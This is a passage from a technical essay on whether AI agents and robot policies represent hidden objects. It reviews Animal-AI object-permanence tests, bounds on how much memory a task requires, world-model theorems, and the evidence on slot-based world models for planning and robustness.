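|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 47.2 | 60.8 | 70.8 | 69.2 | 70.8 | 68.2 |
| Memoryless agent | 41.8 | 11.5 | 58.0 | 3.9 | 68.4 | 48.6 |
| Random agents | 12.5 | 6.7 | 8.7 | 3.3 | 7.2 | 3.1 |
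| Dreamer 1 | 4.2 | 2.1 | 44.2 | 3.7 | 12.9 | 6.7 |
| Dreamer 2 | 3.2 | 0.0 | 42.9 | 3.1 | 20.2 | 4.8 |
| Dreamer 3 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 70.4 | 5.7 | 40.6 | 21.4 |
| Dreamer 4 | 6.5 | 7.0 | 20.8 | 5.7 | 26.6 | 25.4 |
| Dreamer 5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.6 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PPO 1–5 (range) | 0.0–6.5 | 0.0–3.7 | 0.0–36.7 | 0.0–4.7 | 0.0–12.5 | 0.0 –1.6 |

Hiding the ball made little difference to the children's performance. They did better on the hidden cups than on the visible ones, but the difference was not statistically significant, and they played only one cup control. Their overall success rate rose with age, from 68 percent of tasks at age four to 86 percent at age seven.

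The trained agents' scores on the hidden cups are almost no evidence about memory. None of the ten passed more than 6.5 percent of the controls, which is worse than moving at random, so they would probably have failed wherever the ball was. The grid gives better evidence. Dreamer 3 matched the children when the ball was visible but passed only 5.7 percent of the tests when it wasn't, while picking a hole at random would succeed between 8 and 25 percent of the time, depending on the number of holes. Dreamer 3 could clearly reach a ball in a hole, so poor steering is a much less likely explanation for its failure on the hidden version.

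Hiding the ball hardly lowered Dreamer 4's score on the chick tests. That is not enough to show object permanence, because the memoryless agent passed nearly twice as many of the same tests.

Voudouris and colleagues do not report the paths the agents took, but the memoryless agent's rules may explain why it did so well here. It goes round walls, and in these tests the ball is behind a wall, so going round leads to the ball when there is only one. With two walls, the agent has a fair chance of choosing the right one and may be able to try the other if it chooses wrongly. Once the ball comes into view, the agent approaches it as it would in a control.

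The cup tests remove these advantages because there are three hiding places and the agent can't leave the first one it enters. If it chose at random and otherwise did as well as in the controls, where it scored 41.8 percent, it would pass a third as often, or 13.9 percent of the time. It actually scored 11.5 percent. For the chick tests, which have two hiding places, the same calculation gives 34.2 percent. The agent scored much higher, at 48.6 percent, as we would expect if some arenas had only one wall or allowed a second try. The grid tests have no walls to go round, and the agent did about as badly on them as the random agents.

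This is why Voudouris and colleagues pair the chick tests with the cup and grid tests. An agent that goes to where it last saw the ball can pass the cup and grid tests, but in a chick test with a blackout it would go to the middle of the arena, where the ball was when the lights went out. An agent that searches behind the largest wall can pass many of the chick tests, but the cup screens are equally wide and the grid has no screens. So neither rule can produce high scores across all three families of tests.

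An agent that used both rules might still succeed without representing the ball. It could go to where it last saw the ball and, if it found nothing there, look behind the largest wall. It would fail some of the chick tests, since the largest wall isn't always the right one. But each rule an agent might combine with others needs its own test, and a test battery covers only the rules its designers thought of.

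The results also don't show that these learning methods can't produce object permanence. Dreamer 1 passed 80 percent of the basic tasks, but Dreamer 4, which trained for three times as long on a wider range of tasks, passed only 11 percent. Agents that have trouble reaching a ball in plain view have little chance to learn that remembering it helps. Voudouris and colleagues limit their conclusion to the settings and training tasks they used.

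### The "fraudsters"

Even with the right tests, researchers can miss a substitute strategy if they pool the scores. In *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023) tried to infer an agent's abilities from its pattern of passes and failures. They invented 30 synthetic agents so that they would know the correct abilities in advance. Each agent was a set of simulated results, rather than a trained network, generated from a rule such as "pass 95 percent of tasks, but only 10 percent of those with lava".

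The researchers split into two teams. One designed the agents and simulated their results on 2,188 Animal-AI tasks, from the same three families and a set of basic tasks. The other team, which did not know the designs, had to infer them from the results. It used a statistical model that compares each ability with what a task demands. For memory, for example,

P(remembering) = σ(memory ability − seconds hidden)

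where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If an agent's memory ability is four seconds, it has a 50 percent chance of remembering a target hidden for four seconds and an 88 percent chance for one hidden for two. The model multiplies the probabilities for permanence, navigation and vision, because an agent that lacks one of these can't make up for it with another. It then finds the abilities that best explain the results.

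The second team described about three quarters of the agents correctly. It was especially good with agents that had object permanence but one weakness. When an agent failed mostly on tasks with lava, the model lowered its estimate of the agent's ability to handle lava and kept its estimate of object permanence high.

The second team wrongly judged that two agents, which the designers called fraudsters, had object permanence. Both agents followed the rule of going to where they had last seen the target. They succeeded almost every time the rule worked, but when it didn't, one always failed and the other passed a quarter of the time. Across all the tasks, they passed 99 and 94 percent. The team described one as a high performer and thought the other had a slight bias to the left.

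The data contained little evidence against these agents. Only 36 of the 2,188 tasks were chick tests with a hidden target, so an agent could fail all of them and still pass 98 percent of tasks overall. The model also didn't include task family as a variable. Anyone who looked at those 36 results separately would have seen the problem at once. Burden and colleagues therefore suggest giving the chick tests more weight when an agent does well on everything else. Their result shows that pooling tasks can hide such failures, though behaviour can still expose them.

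It is also debatable how much agents lack if they don't represent the ball. They remember a place while the target is out of sight, which the memoryless agent can't do and which is all the cup task requires. But their memory isn't of the ball, so they can't use it to infer that the ball has rolled on.

### Robot policies and two mugs

Recent robot policies have learned from far more varied data than the Animal-AI agents, but they do no better on a simple permanence test. Guru, Argus and colleagues (2026), in *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense*, tested five of them in 1,000 simulated indoor environments. Two upside-down mugs hang above a surface, with a ball under one. The mugs fall, and the robot must pick up the mug covering the ball. For the first five seconds, the simulator gives the robot camera images but blocks its movements, so the robot can't reach towards the ball while it is visible and use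 the position of its arm as a reminder.

π0.5 and DreamZero each succeeded in 0.3 percent of the environments, and π0, π0-FAST and MolmoAct2 never succeeded. Guru and colleagues explain that none of these policies has a memory, so they can't solve the task except by luck.

The lack of memory can't be the whole explanation. Guru and colleagues also tested a system that chose a mug at random and used a separate grasping policy to lift it. It had no memory either, but it succeeded much more often, in 17.3 percent of the environments. The five policies must therefore have had trouble with something else, such as lifting the mugs or understanding what to do with them. The paper gives a possible reason when discussing other tasks. All five policies were fine-tuned on DROID, a collection of robot demonstrations in which the instructions almost never mention a hidden target. Without scores for the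 same task with transparent mugs, we can't separate these problems from the lack of memory, just as we can't for the trained agents in the cup task.

A more informative comparison is between two other systems that shared a grasping policy. In one, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, a model that can use the earlier images, pointed to the mug to lift. Success was 28.2 percent with this model and 17.3 percent without it. If random choice picks the right mug half the time, the grasping policy lifts about 35 percent of the mugs it tries, and the model must have pointed to the right mug about 82 percent of the time. So most of the remaining failures came from grasping rather than memory.

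The model may still have stored only a location. The task comes from a stage in Piaget's account of infancy when a child can find an object after watching it disappear but doesn't have to follow it through hidden movements. The mugs stay where they land, so one of Burden and colleagues' fraudsters would choose the right mug every time.

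## When a task forces an agent to keep information about objects

The fraudster agents in Burden and colleagues' experiment remembered only where they had last seen the target, which was enough for the cup task. We can calculate the minimum amount of information an agent must keep during the delay to reach a given success rate, but an agent can keep that much information without representing the ball.

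### The minimum for the cup task

Suppose the ball is equally likely to be in any of k hiding places. When the agent commits to one of them, it and its surroundings are in one of m distinguishable states, where m is at most k. These states cover anything that could influence the choice, including the agent's activations, its heading and any mug it has nudged. They exclude the ball, because the agent can't perceive it until after choosing.

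A policy assigns a hiding place, c(i), to each state i. The agent succeeds when it is in state i and the ball is at c(i), so

P(success) = Σᵢ P(state i, and ball at c(i)) ≤ Σᵢ P(ball at c(i)) = m/k

The inequality holds because the probability that two events both happen can't exceed the probability of either one. Each state therefore adds at most 1/k. Choosing at random within a state doesn't help, since a random policy's expected result is an average of the results of deterministic policies.

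With three cups, an agent with a single state has no memory and can find the ball at most 1/3 of the time. The best success rate rises to 2/3 with two states (one bit) and to 1 with three. An agent can reach 2/3 by using one state for "left" and the other for "not left", and always going to the middle cup in the second case. It then succeeds whenever the ball is on the left or in the middle.

If the hiding places aren't equally likely, the best success rate is the sum of the m largest probabilities. If a ball falls on the left 80 percent of the time, an agent with no memory can succeed in 80 percent of episodes by always choosing left, so a high score on such a task is weak evidence of memory.

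The bound also implies that an agent with success rate p needs at least pk states. An agent that finds the ball in 70 percent of episodes with 12 holes needs at least nine, since 0.7 × 12 is 8.4. The robot policy in *μVLA* that picked the matching cube out of five in 94 percent of episodes needed at least five states, assuming that the colours were equally common and nothing in view revealed the answer.

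But the bound is the same wherever the states are and whatever form they take. The three states could be three headings, three patterns in a hidden state or three stored images. A pattern could encode the ball's coordinates, the screen to go behind or an instruction to turn left. Any of these allows a perfect score, so we can't tell from a perfect score which one the agent has.

### What an agent can afford to forget

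An agent that sees only part of its environment can do as well as possible by working from its belief state, the probability distribution over possible states of the world given everything it has observed and done. After each action a and new observation o′, it updates its belief b by

b′(s′) ∝ O(o′ | s′) Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

T is the probability that the world moves from state s to state s′, O is the probability of the observation in the new state, and ∝ means the results are rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose a robot gives the left, middle and right cups probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 of hiding an object. Someone swaps the left and middle cups in full view, so the probabilities become 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. The robot then lifts the middle cup and finds nothing. That rules out the middle cup, and rescaling the other two probabilities gives 0.6 for the left cup and 0.4 for the right.

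The belief is enough because the future depends only on the present state of the world and the agent's future actions. If two histories produce the same belief, any given plan has the same chances of each outcome after both, so the same plan is best and the agent doesn't need to remember which history occurred.

An agent can usually forget much of its belief too. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, points out that the classical results show only that an optimal agent can work from beliefs, not that it must. A robot that may lift just one cup needs to know only which cup is most likely to hide the object, so it would act the same way whether the probabilities were 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.6 and 0.4. If it may lift a second cup after a failure, it also needs the order of the cups. It needs the probabilities themselves only if a choice depends on them, such as whether to take another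 look first. In general, an agent can treat two histories alike if the same plan is best after both. Sharing the best next action isn't enough, because a difference between the histories that doesn't matter now may matter later.

Nayebi also calculates what an agent loses by merging histories that call for different actions. Suppose there are two screens, and the ball is on the left with probability 0.9 after one history and 0.1 after another. An agent whose memory is the same in both cases must choose in the same way. If it goes left, it does as well as possible after the first history, but after the second it succeeds 10 percent of the time when it could have succeeded 90 percent of the time. That is a shortfall of 89 percent relative to the best policy, or 44 percent averaged over the two histories, and choosing at random gives the same average. More generally, if the two probabilities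 lie on opposite sides of one half and at least γ away from it, the average shortfall is at least

2γ / (1 + 2γ)

When the agent could have been certain, γ is one half and the shortfall is at least 50 percent, the same as the m/k bound for two hiding places and one state. Nayebi's version extends the bound to uncertain cases and allows for agents that randomise and make some mistakes.

Nayebi also proves that if two agents perform almost perfectly on the same tests and keep only the distinctions they need, they must divide the histories in those tests in the same way. They may still encode those divisions differently, so the tests determine which histories such an agent tells apart, but not whether its memory has a separate part for the ball.

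### Two pellets, or a grape and a pellet

Whether an agent must remember which object is where depends on whether the objects are interchangeable. Suppose someone picks two of three cups at random and hides one item under each. The table shows how many states an agent needs to do as well as possible.

| Items and task | States needed | What the agent must know |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical pellets, lift one cup | 2 | Whether there is a pellet on the left |
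| Two identical pellets, lift two cups | 3 | Which cup is empty |
| A grape worth more than a pellet, lift one cup | 3 | Where the grape is |
| A grape and a pellet, lift one cup after hearing which to fetch | 6 | Where each item is |

In the first task, an agent that knows there is no pellet on the left can lift either of the other cups. Swapping the two pellets never changes the best action, so the agent can forget which is which. Swapping the grape and the pellet does change the best action, but an agent that always wants the grape can still forget where the pellet is. It has to remember both places only if it doesn't learn which item to fetch until both are out of sight.

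Suppose instead that the pellets look the same, but the agent saw someone dip one of them in something bitter. It now has a reason to tell them apart. As long as the cups stay still, it can avoid one place. If the cups move, it has to update which place to avoid, which is a simple form of tracking an individual.

Even the last task in the table doesn't force an agent to have an explicit representation of the grape. The agent's six states could be six unrelated patterns of activations, one for each arrangement, with no part that stands for the grape. A researcher couldn't change the grape's remembered location without replacing the whole pattern, so the memory would fail the test of separability. The agent would still answer every request correctly.

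### What trained networks keep

These minimums apply to any agent, but training may lead a network to keep more. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Belief states of POMDPs and internal states of recurrent RL agents*, measured how much recurrent networks kept as they learned. (POMDP stands for partially observable Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a partially observable task.)

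One of their tasks, the T-Maze, resembles a cup task with two cups. The agent starts at one end of a corridor and sees a sign showing whether a treasure lies up or down at the far end. The sign then disappears, and every step of the corridor looks the same until the agent reaches the junction. An agent that remembers one bit can solve the task by walking to the junction and turning the way the sign showed.

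Lambrechts and colleagues trained five kinds of recurrent network and estimated the mutual information between the hidden state and the correct belief. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, whatever form the relationship takes. In a corridor 50 steps long, the belief covers the positions of the treasure and the agent, which makes 102 possible states, or 6.67 bits. The mutual information rose during training along with the agents' rewards, and the best policies reached about 6.5 bits.

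That is far more than the single bit needed to choose a turn. The networks probably encoded more because they were learning to predict the value of each action, and a reward is worth less the further away it is. With the settings used, the treasure is worth 4 at the junction but 1.46 from the start. A network that predicts these values accurately has to track how far the agent has walked, even though the best action in the corridor is always to go on. The information a network must encode therefore depends on what it is trained to predict as well as on the task.

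The networks lost some, but not all, of the information that served neither purpose. Lambrechts and colleagues added variables that drifted at random and had no effect on the reward, and gave the agent noisy readings of them. During training, the mutual information between the hidden state and the original variables rose, while it fell for the irrelevant ones. Both trends continued long after the agent had found the best policy. With four irrelevant variables, the hidden state still contained more information about them than about the maze, because there was more to know about them. Mutual information also doesn't show whether the network uses the information it keeps.

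A memory test in *Towards mental time travel* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2021) is closer to the task with the grape and the pellet. An agent was placed in a simulated room with three identical boxes. One box at a time, an object jumped out a few times and went back inside. The lids closed, and the agent had to turn its back on the boxes before it learned which object to find. The turn prevented it from using its heading as a reminder, and the late instruction prevented it from choosing a box in advance. Even if the same three objects appeared every time, the agent would have six arrangements to tell apart.

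Lampinen and colleagues compared three kinds of memory. The LSTM, a recurrent network, never learned even the shortest version of the task. TransformerXL, a transformer that can use activations from before its current window, learned the shortest version slowly. Their own design, HCAM (Hierarchical Chunk Attention Memory), divides the past into chunks, stores a summary of each, and uses the summaries to select which chunks to examine in detail. HCAM learned faster than TransformerXL and also mastered a version with a 30-second delay after each object. TransformerXL stayed near chance on that version even with twice as much training.

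This advance let agents remember where things were for longer, but the agent may not have kept a running record of the hidden objects. Like other transformers, HCAM can retrieve its memory of the moment when the object jumped out, which shows which box it came from. That memory is enough because the boxes don't move. If someone shuffled the boxes after closing them, the agent would have to combine that memory with the later movements, though it could still wait for the instruction before doing so. All the agents also learned to reconstruct their images and instructions, and they failed without this extra training, so needing the information to earn a reward was not enough to make these networks learn to keep it.

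### Must a good regulator be a model?

A much older argument seems to establish more than these minimums do. In *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*, Conant and Ashby (1970) set out to prove that anything that controls a system successfully has to model it. If that holds for the ordinary sense of "model", an agent that reliably fetched a ball would need a model of the ball.

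Conant and Ashby's theorem concerns a system that can be in various states, a regulator that responds to them, and an outcome that depends on both. They define successful regulation as minimising the entropy of the outcome, a measure of how much it varies. They prove that the simplest regulator that achieves this minimum always gives the same response to the same state. If two responses to one state led to different outcomes, the regulator could reduce the variation by favouring one of them. If they led to the same outcome, it could drop one without loss.

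This is a weak sense of "model". In the cup task, it covers any rule that matches ramps to positions of the ball, so it adds nothing to the count of three states. It also covers rules that ignore the ball. An agent that never moves always ends up without the ball, so its outcome doesn't vary, and it is a perfect regulator by Conant and Ashby's definition. Its single response to every state also counts as a model. Conant and Ashby note that other regulators can be just as successful without being models, but call them unnecessarily complex. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, an online essay that proposes a stronger version, calls their paper's title and summary possibly "the most misleading title and summary" its author had seen on a mathematics paper.

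Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, take a different approach. They start with a set of good situations, each consisting of a state of the agent and a state of its environment. An agent is a good regulator if there is some group of good situations, R, that it never leaves once it is in one of them. An observer can then interpret each state x of the agent as a belief about the environment:

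ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in R}

The agent "believes" that the environment is in one of the states y that can occur together with its own state x. Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs always change consistently as the agent acts and receives new input, although the agent may forget things.

We can apply this standard to an agent that remembers the ball's position only by facing the correct screen. We count a situation as good if the agent has the ball or can still reach it in time. If, in good situations, the agent faces left only when the ball is on the left, an observer can say that an agent facing left believes the ball is on the left. By this standard, the agent has beliefs about the ball, even though its heading would fail two of the four tests for an explicit object representation.

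Virgo and colleagues accept that some of these beliefs are trivial. A doorstop is a good regulator because it keeps a door open, but it has only one state, so its "belief" never changes. At the other extreme, a detective's beliefs change with every clue. Virgo and colleagues also stress that the observer chooses what counts as the agent's goal and how to interpret its states. Their theorem therefore supports only the broad use of "representation" and doesn't show whether a network has a separate variable for the ball.

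### Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a stronger result, which doesn't depend on an observer's interpretation. If an agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals, its choices contain an accurate model of its environment. This model is an estimate of the transition probabilities, P(s′ | s, a), which give the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) lists uses of the term "world model" that range from video generators to learned simulators.

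They assume that the environment has a finite number of states, that its rules don't change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the full state at every step. It receives a goal, which may be a sequence of subgoals or a choice between several sequences, and the number of subgoals in the longest sequence is the goal's depth. For every goal up to depth n, the agent must succeed at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent. The error in the recovered probability is then at most

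√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If the true probability is 0.8, the agent handles goals of depth 101, and δ is 0.1, the estimate is off by no more than 0.06.

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose we want to know how often a robot's push moves a mug to the next square. We give the robot a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways, and its first action commits it to one of them. In both, it pushes the mug 20 times, putting it back after each success. The first way succeeds if the mug moves at most r times, and the second if it moves more than r times. If the true probability is 0.8, a perfect robot bets on "more than 15", because that happens 63 percent of the time, but against "more than 16", which happens only 41 percent of the time. The robot switches its bet at 16 out of 20, so we can infer the probability of 0.8 from its choices, without seeing its activations or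 watching it push anything.

The theorem does not apply to short-sighted agents. If every goal has to be achieved in the next step, an agent only needs to know which action is most likely to work. It would choose the same action whether that action worked 90 percent of the time or 30 percent, as long as every alternative was worse. Richens and colleagues prove that nothing useful about the probabilities can be recovered from the choices of such an agent, even a perfect one. The model an agent needs can also be partial. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) proves a related result: if an agent is good at tasks involving only the actions its situation allows, its policy must contain an accurate model of those actions.

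Richens and colleagues also tried their method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The recovered models were still fairly accurate, and the average error fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. Nayebi later proved a version of the theorem that requires good performance only on average.

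### From a transition model to a ball

There are two problems with arguing that a sufficiently general agent must represent objects because the world contains objects and the agent has a model of the world.

First, the theorem assumes a fully observed environment. In the cup task, the agent would then see where the ball is at every moment and have nothing to remember. The task also breaks another of the theorem's assumptions, because an agent that enters one of the enclosures can't get out again. More fundamentally, a transition model is general knowledge, such as how often a push moves a mug, and a network can store this in weights that stay the same from one episode to the next. The ball's position in the current episode has to be stored in the network's activations, or in the agent's body or surroundings, so an agent could know exactly how balls behave and still lose track of this one.

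Richens and colleagues left open how their result would change in a partially observed environment, and two later papers addressed this. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that see only part of the state, or none of it. But the goals still refer to the true state, so an agent can achieve one without noticing. In the proof, a perfect agent makes one informed bet with its first action and can then move at random. It needs to know the probabilities but doesn't have to remember where anything is. Cifuentes points out that the result no longer holds if the goals refer only to what the agent observes.

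Nayebi's theorems apply more directly to hidden objects, because they concern bets on future observations after different histories. For example, an agent might bet on whether it will see the ball after climbing the left ramp. To bet well, it must remember enough to distinguish a drop on the left from a drop elsewhere. These simple bets show only whether the agent considers an observation more likely than not. To recover the probability itself, Nayebi has the agent choose between the bet and lotteries with known odds. But each conclusion covers only the distinctions that the bets test. If no bet depends on which of two pellets lies where, the agent can forget it.

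The second problem, which would remain even if the agent saw everything, is that these theorems treat a state as a label, with no division into objects. Suppose a ball can be in three places and an agent in ten, which makes 30 states. One model could be a table that treats these as 30 unrelated labels. Another could have one part for the ball and one for the agent. If both give the same probabilities and the agent plans with them in the same way, it will make the same choices with either, so no set of bets can reveal which one it has. The theorem guarantees the probabilities, and the table supplies them without any variable for the ball.

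With the table, the agent has to learn the effect of a step to the left separately for each position of the ball, while the divided model can learn it once. If someone added a fourth cup, the table would have no entries for the ten new states. The divided model could reuse what it had learned about how the agent moves and would have to learn only about the new hiding place.

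## Whether building in object slots makes agents more competent

Designers can give a world model's network a slot for each object instead of relying on training to divide the model into objects. Slots often help when a scene changes in appearance, but some agents without slots do just as well, and some agents with them do worse.

### How slot attention works

Most slot models use slot attention, a method from *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues, 2020). An image encoder turns the picture into a grid of feature vectors, each describing one patch and its position. The slots start as random vectors drawn from a single distribution, so any slot can come to represent any object. The method then repeats three steps, usually for three rounds.

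In the first step, the network divides each patch among the slots. The share of patch n that goes to slot k is

aₙₖ = exp(mₙₖ) / Σⱼ exp(mₙⱼ)

where mₙₖ measures how well the patch matches the slot's present contents. If a patch of the ball matches three slots with scores of 3, 1 and 0, they receive 84, 11 and 4 percent of it. The shares of a patch always add up to 1, so the slots compete: one can gain a patch only if the others lose it.

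In the second step, the network averages all the patches' features for each slot, weighted by that slot's shares. In the third, a small recurrent network combines this average with the slot's old contents. A slot that has received most of the ball's patches will then match the rest better in the next round. Locatello and colleagues found that a slot could still cover parts of several objects after the first round, but by the second, slots had begun to specialise in single objects.

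Training doesn't require object labels. A decoder redraws the image from the slots, each slot producing one region, and training reduces the difference between the redrawn image and the original. On scenes with up to six simple shapes, the regions scored 98.8 on the adjusted Rand index (ARI), where 100 is a perfect match with the true objects and a random grouping scores about 0.

But nothing in the method refers to objects. Locatello and colleagues point out that it could equally well group patches by colour or location. In one of five training runs on images of simple block shapes, the method divided the images into stripes.

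### Keeping a slot on the same object

If the network starts afresh on every frame of a video, the ball may land in slot 2 in one frame and slot 4 in the next. *Conditional Object-Centric Learning from Video* (Kipf, Elsayed and colleagues, 2021) introduced SAVi, a video version of slot attention that starts each frame with the slots from the previous one. It predicts how they will change, then corrects the prediction using the new image. On simple synthetic videos, with ARI measured so that each object had to keep the same slot throughout, SAVi scored 92.8 and slot attention applied to each frame separately scored 7.3.

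SAVi can still miss an object that enters late. *Object-Centric Temporal Consistency via Conditional Autoregressive Inductive Biases* (2024) explains that this happens because several empty slots compete for the new object and end up sharing it.

Objects that go out of sight are harder still to track. *Temporally Consistent Object-Centric Learning by Contrasting Slots* (Manasyan, Seitzer and colleagues, 2024) gives examples in which a model called VideoSAURv2 fails the test of persistence, because it moves a slot to a different object when the slot's original object is almost completely hidden. The paper's own model, SlotContrast, learns to keep each slot similar to itself in the previous frame and different from all other slots, and it kept its slots on the right objects in those examples. On ordinary YouTube videos, though, its ARI over the whole video was only 38.0, compared with 31.2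 for VideoSAURv2.

### Do better slots make better plans?

*Better Slots, Better Worlds* (Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents plan better when their slots separate objects more cleanly. The world model predicts the next slots from the current slots and a possible action. The planner samples 300 action sequences and keeps the 30 whose predicted slots come closest to those of a goal image. It then samples new sequences similar to the ones it kept and selects again, for 30 rounds in total.

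In the main task, PushT, a disc has to push a T-shaped block into a target position. Random actions succeed 2 percent of the time. The researchers saved SlotContrast at several points in its training and built a world model on each version, keeping everything else the same. Planning success rose with slot quality. Its correlation was 0.96 with ARI and 0.94 with a measure of how closely the slots' outlines fit the objects. The gains levelled off once the slots separated the objects well.

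In a second task, where a robot arm moves a cube, the gains levelled off much earlier. The quality scores depend mainly on the arm, which is large and easy to separate, while the task depends on the small cube. Random actions also succeed 48 percent of the time, which leaves less room for improvement.

These correlations don't isolate the effect of separating objects, because the later versions of SlotContrast also had more training and may have encoded positions more accurately. Another comparison suggests that clean slots help but aren't essential. The older VideoSAUR model splits the PushT objects across slots and mixes them with the background, yet planning with it succeeded 74.7 percent of the time, compared with 84.7 percent with SlotContrast.

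VideoSAUR caught up, with 85.3 percent success, when the researchers gave the world model information about the agent's own body and trained it to predict a hidden slot from the others. SlotContrast gained almost nothing from the body information. Without that information, training with one hidden slot reduced SlotContrast's success to 72.0 percent, and training with two reduced it to 34.0 percent. These additions therefore seem to compensate for poor slots. *Slot-MPC* (2026) also reports more efficient planning with slots than with representations of the whole scene.

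### New colours, lighting and clutter

Slots should help most when a scene changes in ways the agent has never seen. *stable-worldmodel* (2026), which presents the software platform Nazirjonov and colleagues used, found that even mild visual changes sharply reduced planning success for most world models.

Nazirjonov and colleagues compared their slot model with two models without slots. LeWM compresses each image into one vector and learns its image encoder from scratch. DINO-WM predicts a grid of patch features from DINOv2, an image network pretrained on a large collection of pictures.

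When objects in PushT changed colour, the slot model kept the highest success rate, while DINO-WM's fell moderately and LeWM's collapsed. A new background colour lowered all three success rates, LeWM's the most. In the cube task, the slot model and DINO-WM stayed close to their usual success rates under every change. All three models failed when an object in PushT changed shape, because a different shape also moves differently when pushed.

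DINO-WM kept much of the robustness without slots, and Nazirjonov and colleagues conclude that pretrained features are probably the main source. A comparison with LeWM alone would have suggested that slots were the reason. The remaining gap between the slot model and DINO-WM may not come from slots either, because the slot model used features from DINOv3, while DINO-WM used the older DINOv2.

*Spotlighting Task-Relevant Features* (Chapin, Machado and colleagues, 2026) compares robot policies trained on 196 pretrained patch features from DINOv2 with policies trained on ten slots computed from those same features. The table gives success rates in percent.

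| Change to the scene | Patch features | Slots |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, new textures | 27 | 48 |
| Simulation, new lighting | 52 | 71 |
| Simulation, extra objects | 39 | 21 |
| Real robot, new textures | 8 | 29 |
| Real robot, extra objects | 6 | 27 |

This is better evidence for slots, but the policies differed in more than their slots. The slot layer had extra training on photographs and could pass information between frames.

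Slots did worse in one case, when the researchers added objects to the simulated scenes. Features of the new objects leaked into the slots that held the gripper or the target. Chapin and colleagues then varied the number of slots in a version trained on robot videos. In scenes with extra objects, success rose from 34 percent with four slots to 60 percent with 20. But in ordinary scenes, going from ten slots to 20 reduced success from 76 to about 61 percent, perhaps because the model split objects into parts and the policy had more slots to sort through. The best number of slots therefore depends on how cluttered the scene will be, which a designer may not know in advance.

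### When a policy has to learn from the slots

The planner in PushT compares predicted slots directly with goal slots, but a policy has to learn how to act on them, and this can fail even when the world model is good. *When Object-Centric World Models Meet Policy Learning* (Ferraro, Nakano and colleagues, 2025) introduces DLPWM, a world model that describes a scene as a set of particles. These serve the same purpose as slots but don't come from slot attention. Each particle has separate numbers for position, depth, size, transparency and appearance. The paper compares DLPWM with DreamerV3, which represents the scene as a whole.

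DLPWM modelled images at least as well as DreamerV3. On unfamiliar combinations of shape and colour, its reconstructions had an error of 0.064 on a measure of perceptual difference, compared with 0.096 for DreamerV3. Both models' predictions 15 steps ahead had an error of 0.118 on the same measure. But on a cube-lifting task, policies trained on DLPWM earned less reward than those trained on DreamerV3. They learned to reach the cube within the first 100,000 steps, then struggled to grasp and lift it.

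To find out why, Ferraro and colleagues examined 39 moments of contact in ten episodes. The numbers for an object's position, size and appearance began to shift up to ten frames before contact, when the arm was close. This is a failure of separability, because the arm's approach altered the record of an object that had not yet moved. Ferraro and colleagues suspect that these shifts made the policy unstable, but they didn't remove the shifts to see whether grasping improved, and they trained each system only twice. They also report policy results only for the ordinary cube, so we can't tell whether the particles would help a policy with new shapes and colours.

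Slots have worked better in some other agents. STICA, from *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Nishimoto and Matsubara, 2026), navigates among obstacles using a first-person camera. Its average score over eight tasks was 12.4, compared with 10.2 for DreamerV3 and 8.4 for TWM, a transformer world model without slots. DreamerV3 scored higher on one of the simpler tasks, with 19.1 to STICA's 13.6.

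Nishimoto and Matsubara then tested STICA with parts removed on two of the tasks. An object-based world model alone was only slightly better than TWM. Letting the policy also attend to individual slots improved performance more, and adding a mechanism that directed this attention towards relevant objects improved it substantially. So most of the benefit came from how the policy used the slots.

In *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and Panov (2026) built a slot-based version of EfficientZeroV2, an agent that plans by searching through possible futures. They found no clear benefit, since the slot-based version performed about as well as the original at reaching for an object and lifting a block.

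### Where positions are measured from

Even perfect separation of objects can leave an agent with a poor description of the scene. Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, read each object's type, position and velocity directly from the memory of Atari games, so the agents didn't have to find the objects. They then changed only the point from which they measured positions and velocities. Most such agents receive coordinates measured from a corner of the screen. Derstroff and colleagues instead subtracted the position of an anchor object, usually the player's character:

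Δpᵢ = pᵢ − p(anchor)

They made the same change to velocities. Suppose the player is in column 0 and a cauldron is in column 5 of the same row. If both move four columns to the right, their screen coordinates change but the cauldron is still five columns to the player's right, so an agent given relative positions has to learn what to do only once.

On 13 Atari games, scored so that random play gets 0 and a human gets 1, switching to relative positions raised a transformer agent's score from 0.54 to 1.10 and a simpler network's from 0.62 to 0.77. An agent that received only pixels scored 0.69, so an exact list of objects was worse than no list until the positions were relative to something useful.

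The choice of anchor matters too. In a game of tag, the agent had 500 steps to catch a target as often as it could while other objects moved around as distractions.

| Positions measured from | Catches |
|---|---|
| A fixed origin | 1.8 |
| A fixed landmark | 1.4 |
| A distracting object | 0.7 |
| The target | 20.7 |
| The player | 22.4 |

Positions relative to a landmark and positions relative to the player both stay the same if the whole scene shifts. The landmark didn't work well, so this can't be the whole advantage of measuring from the player. The agent seems to have needed positions measured from something that mattered to its next move. This resembles deictic representation, which describes a thing by its relation to the agent, as in "five columns to my right". But these agents still received each object separately, so the experiments don't show whether the right frame of reference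 would be enough without separate objects.

### Slots as evidence about need

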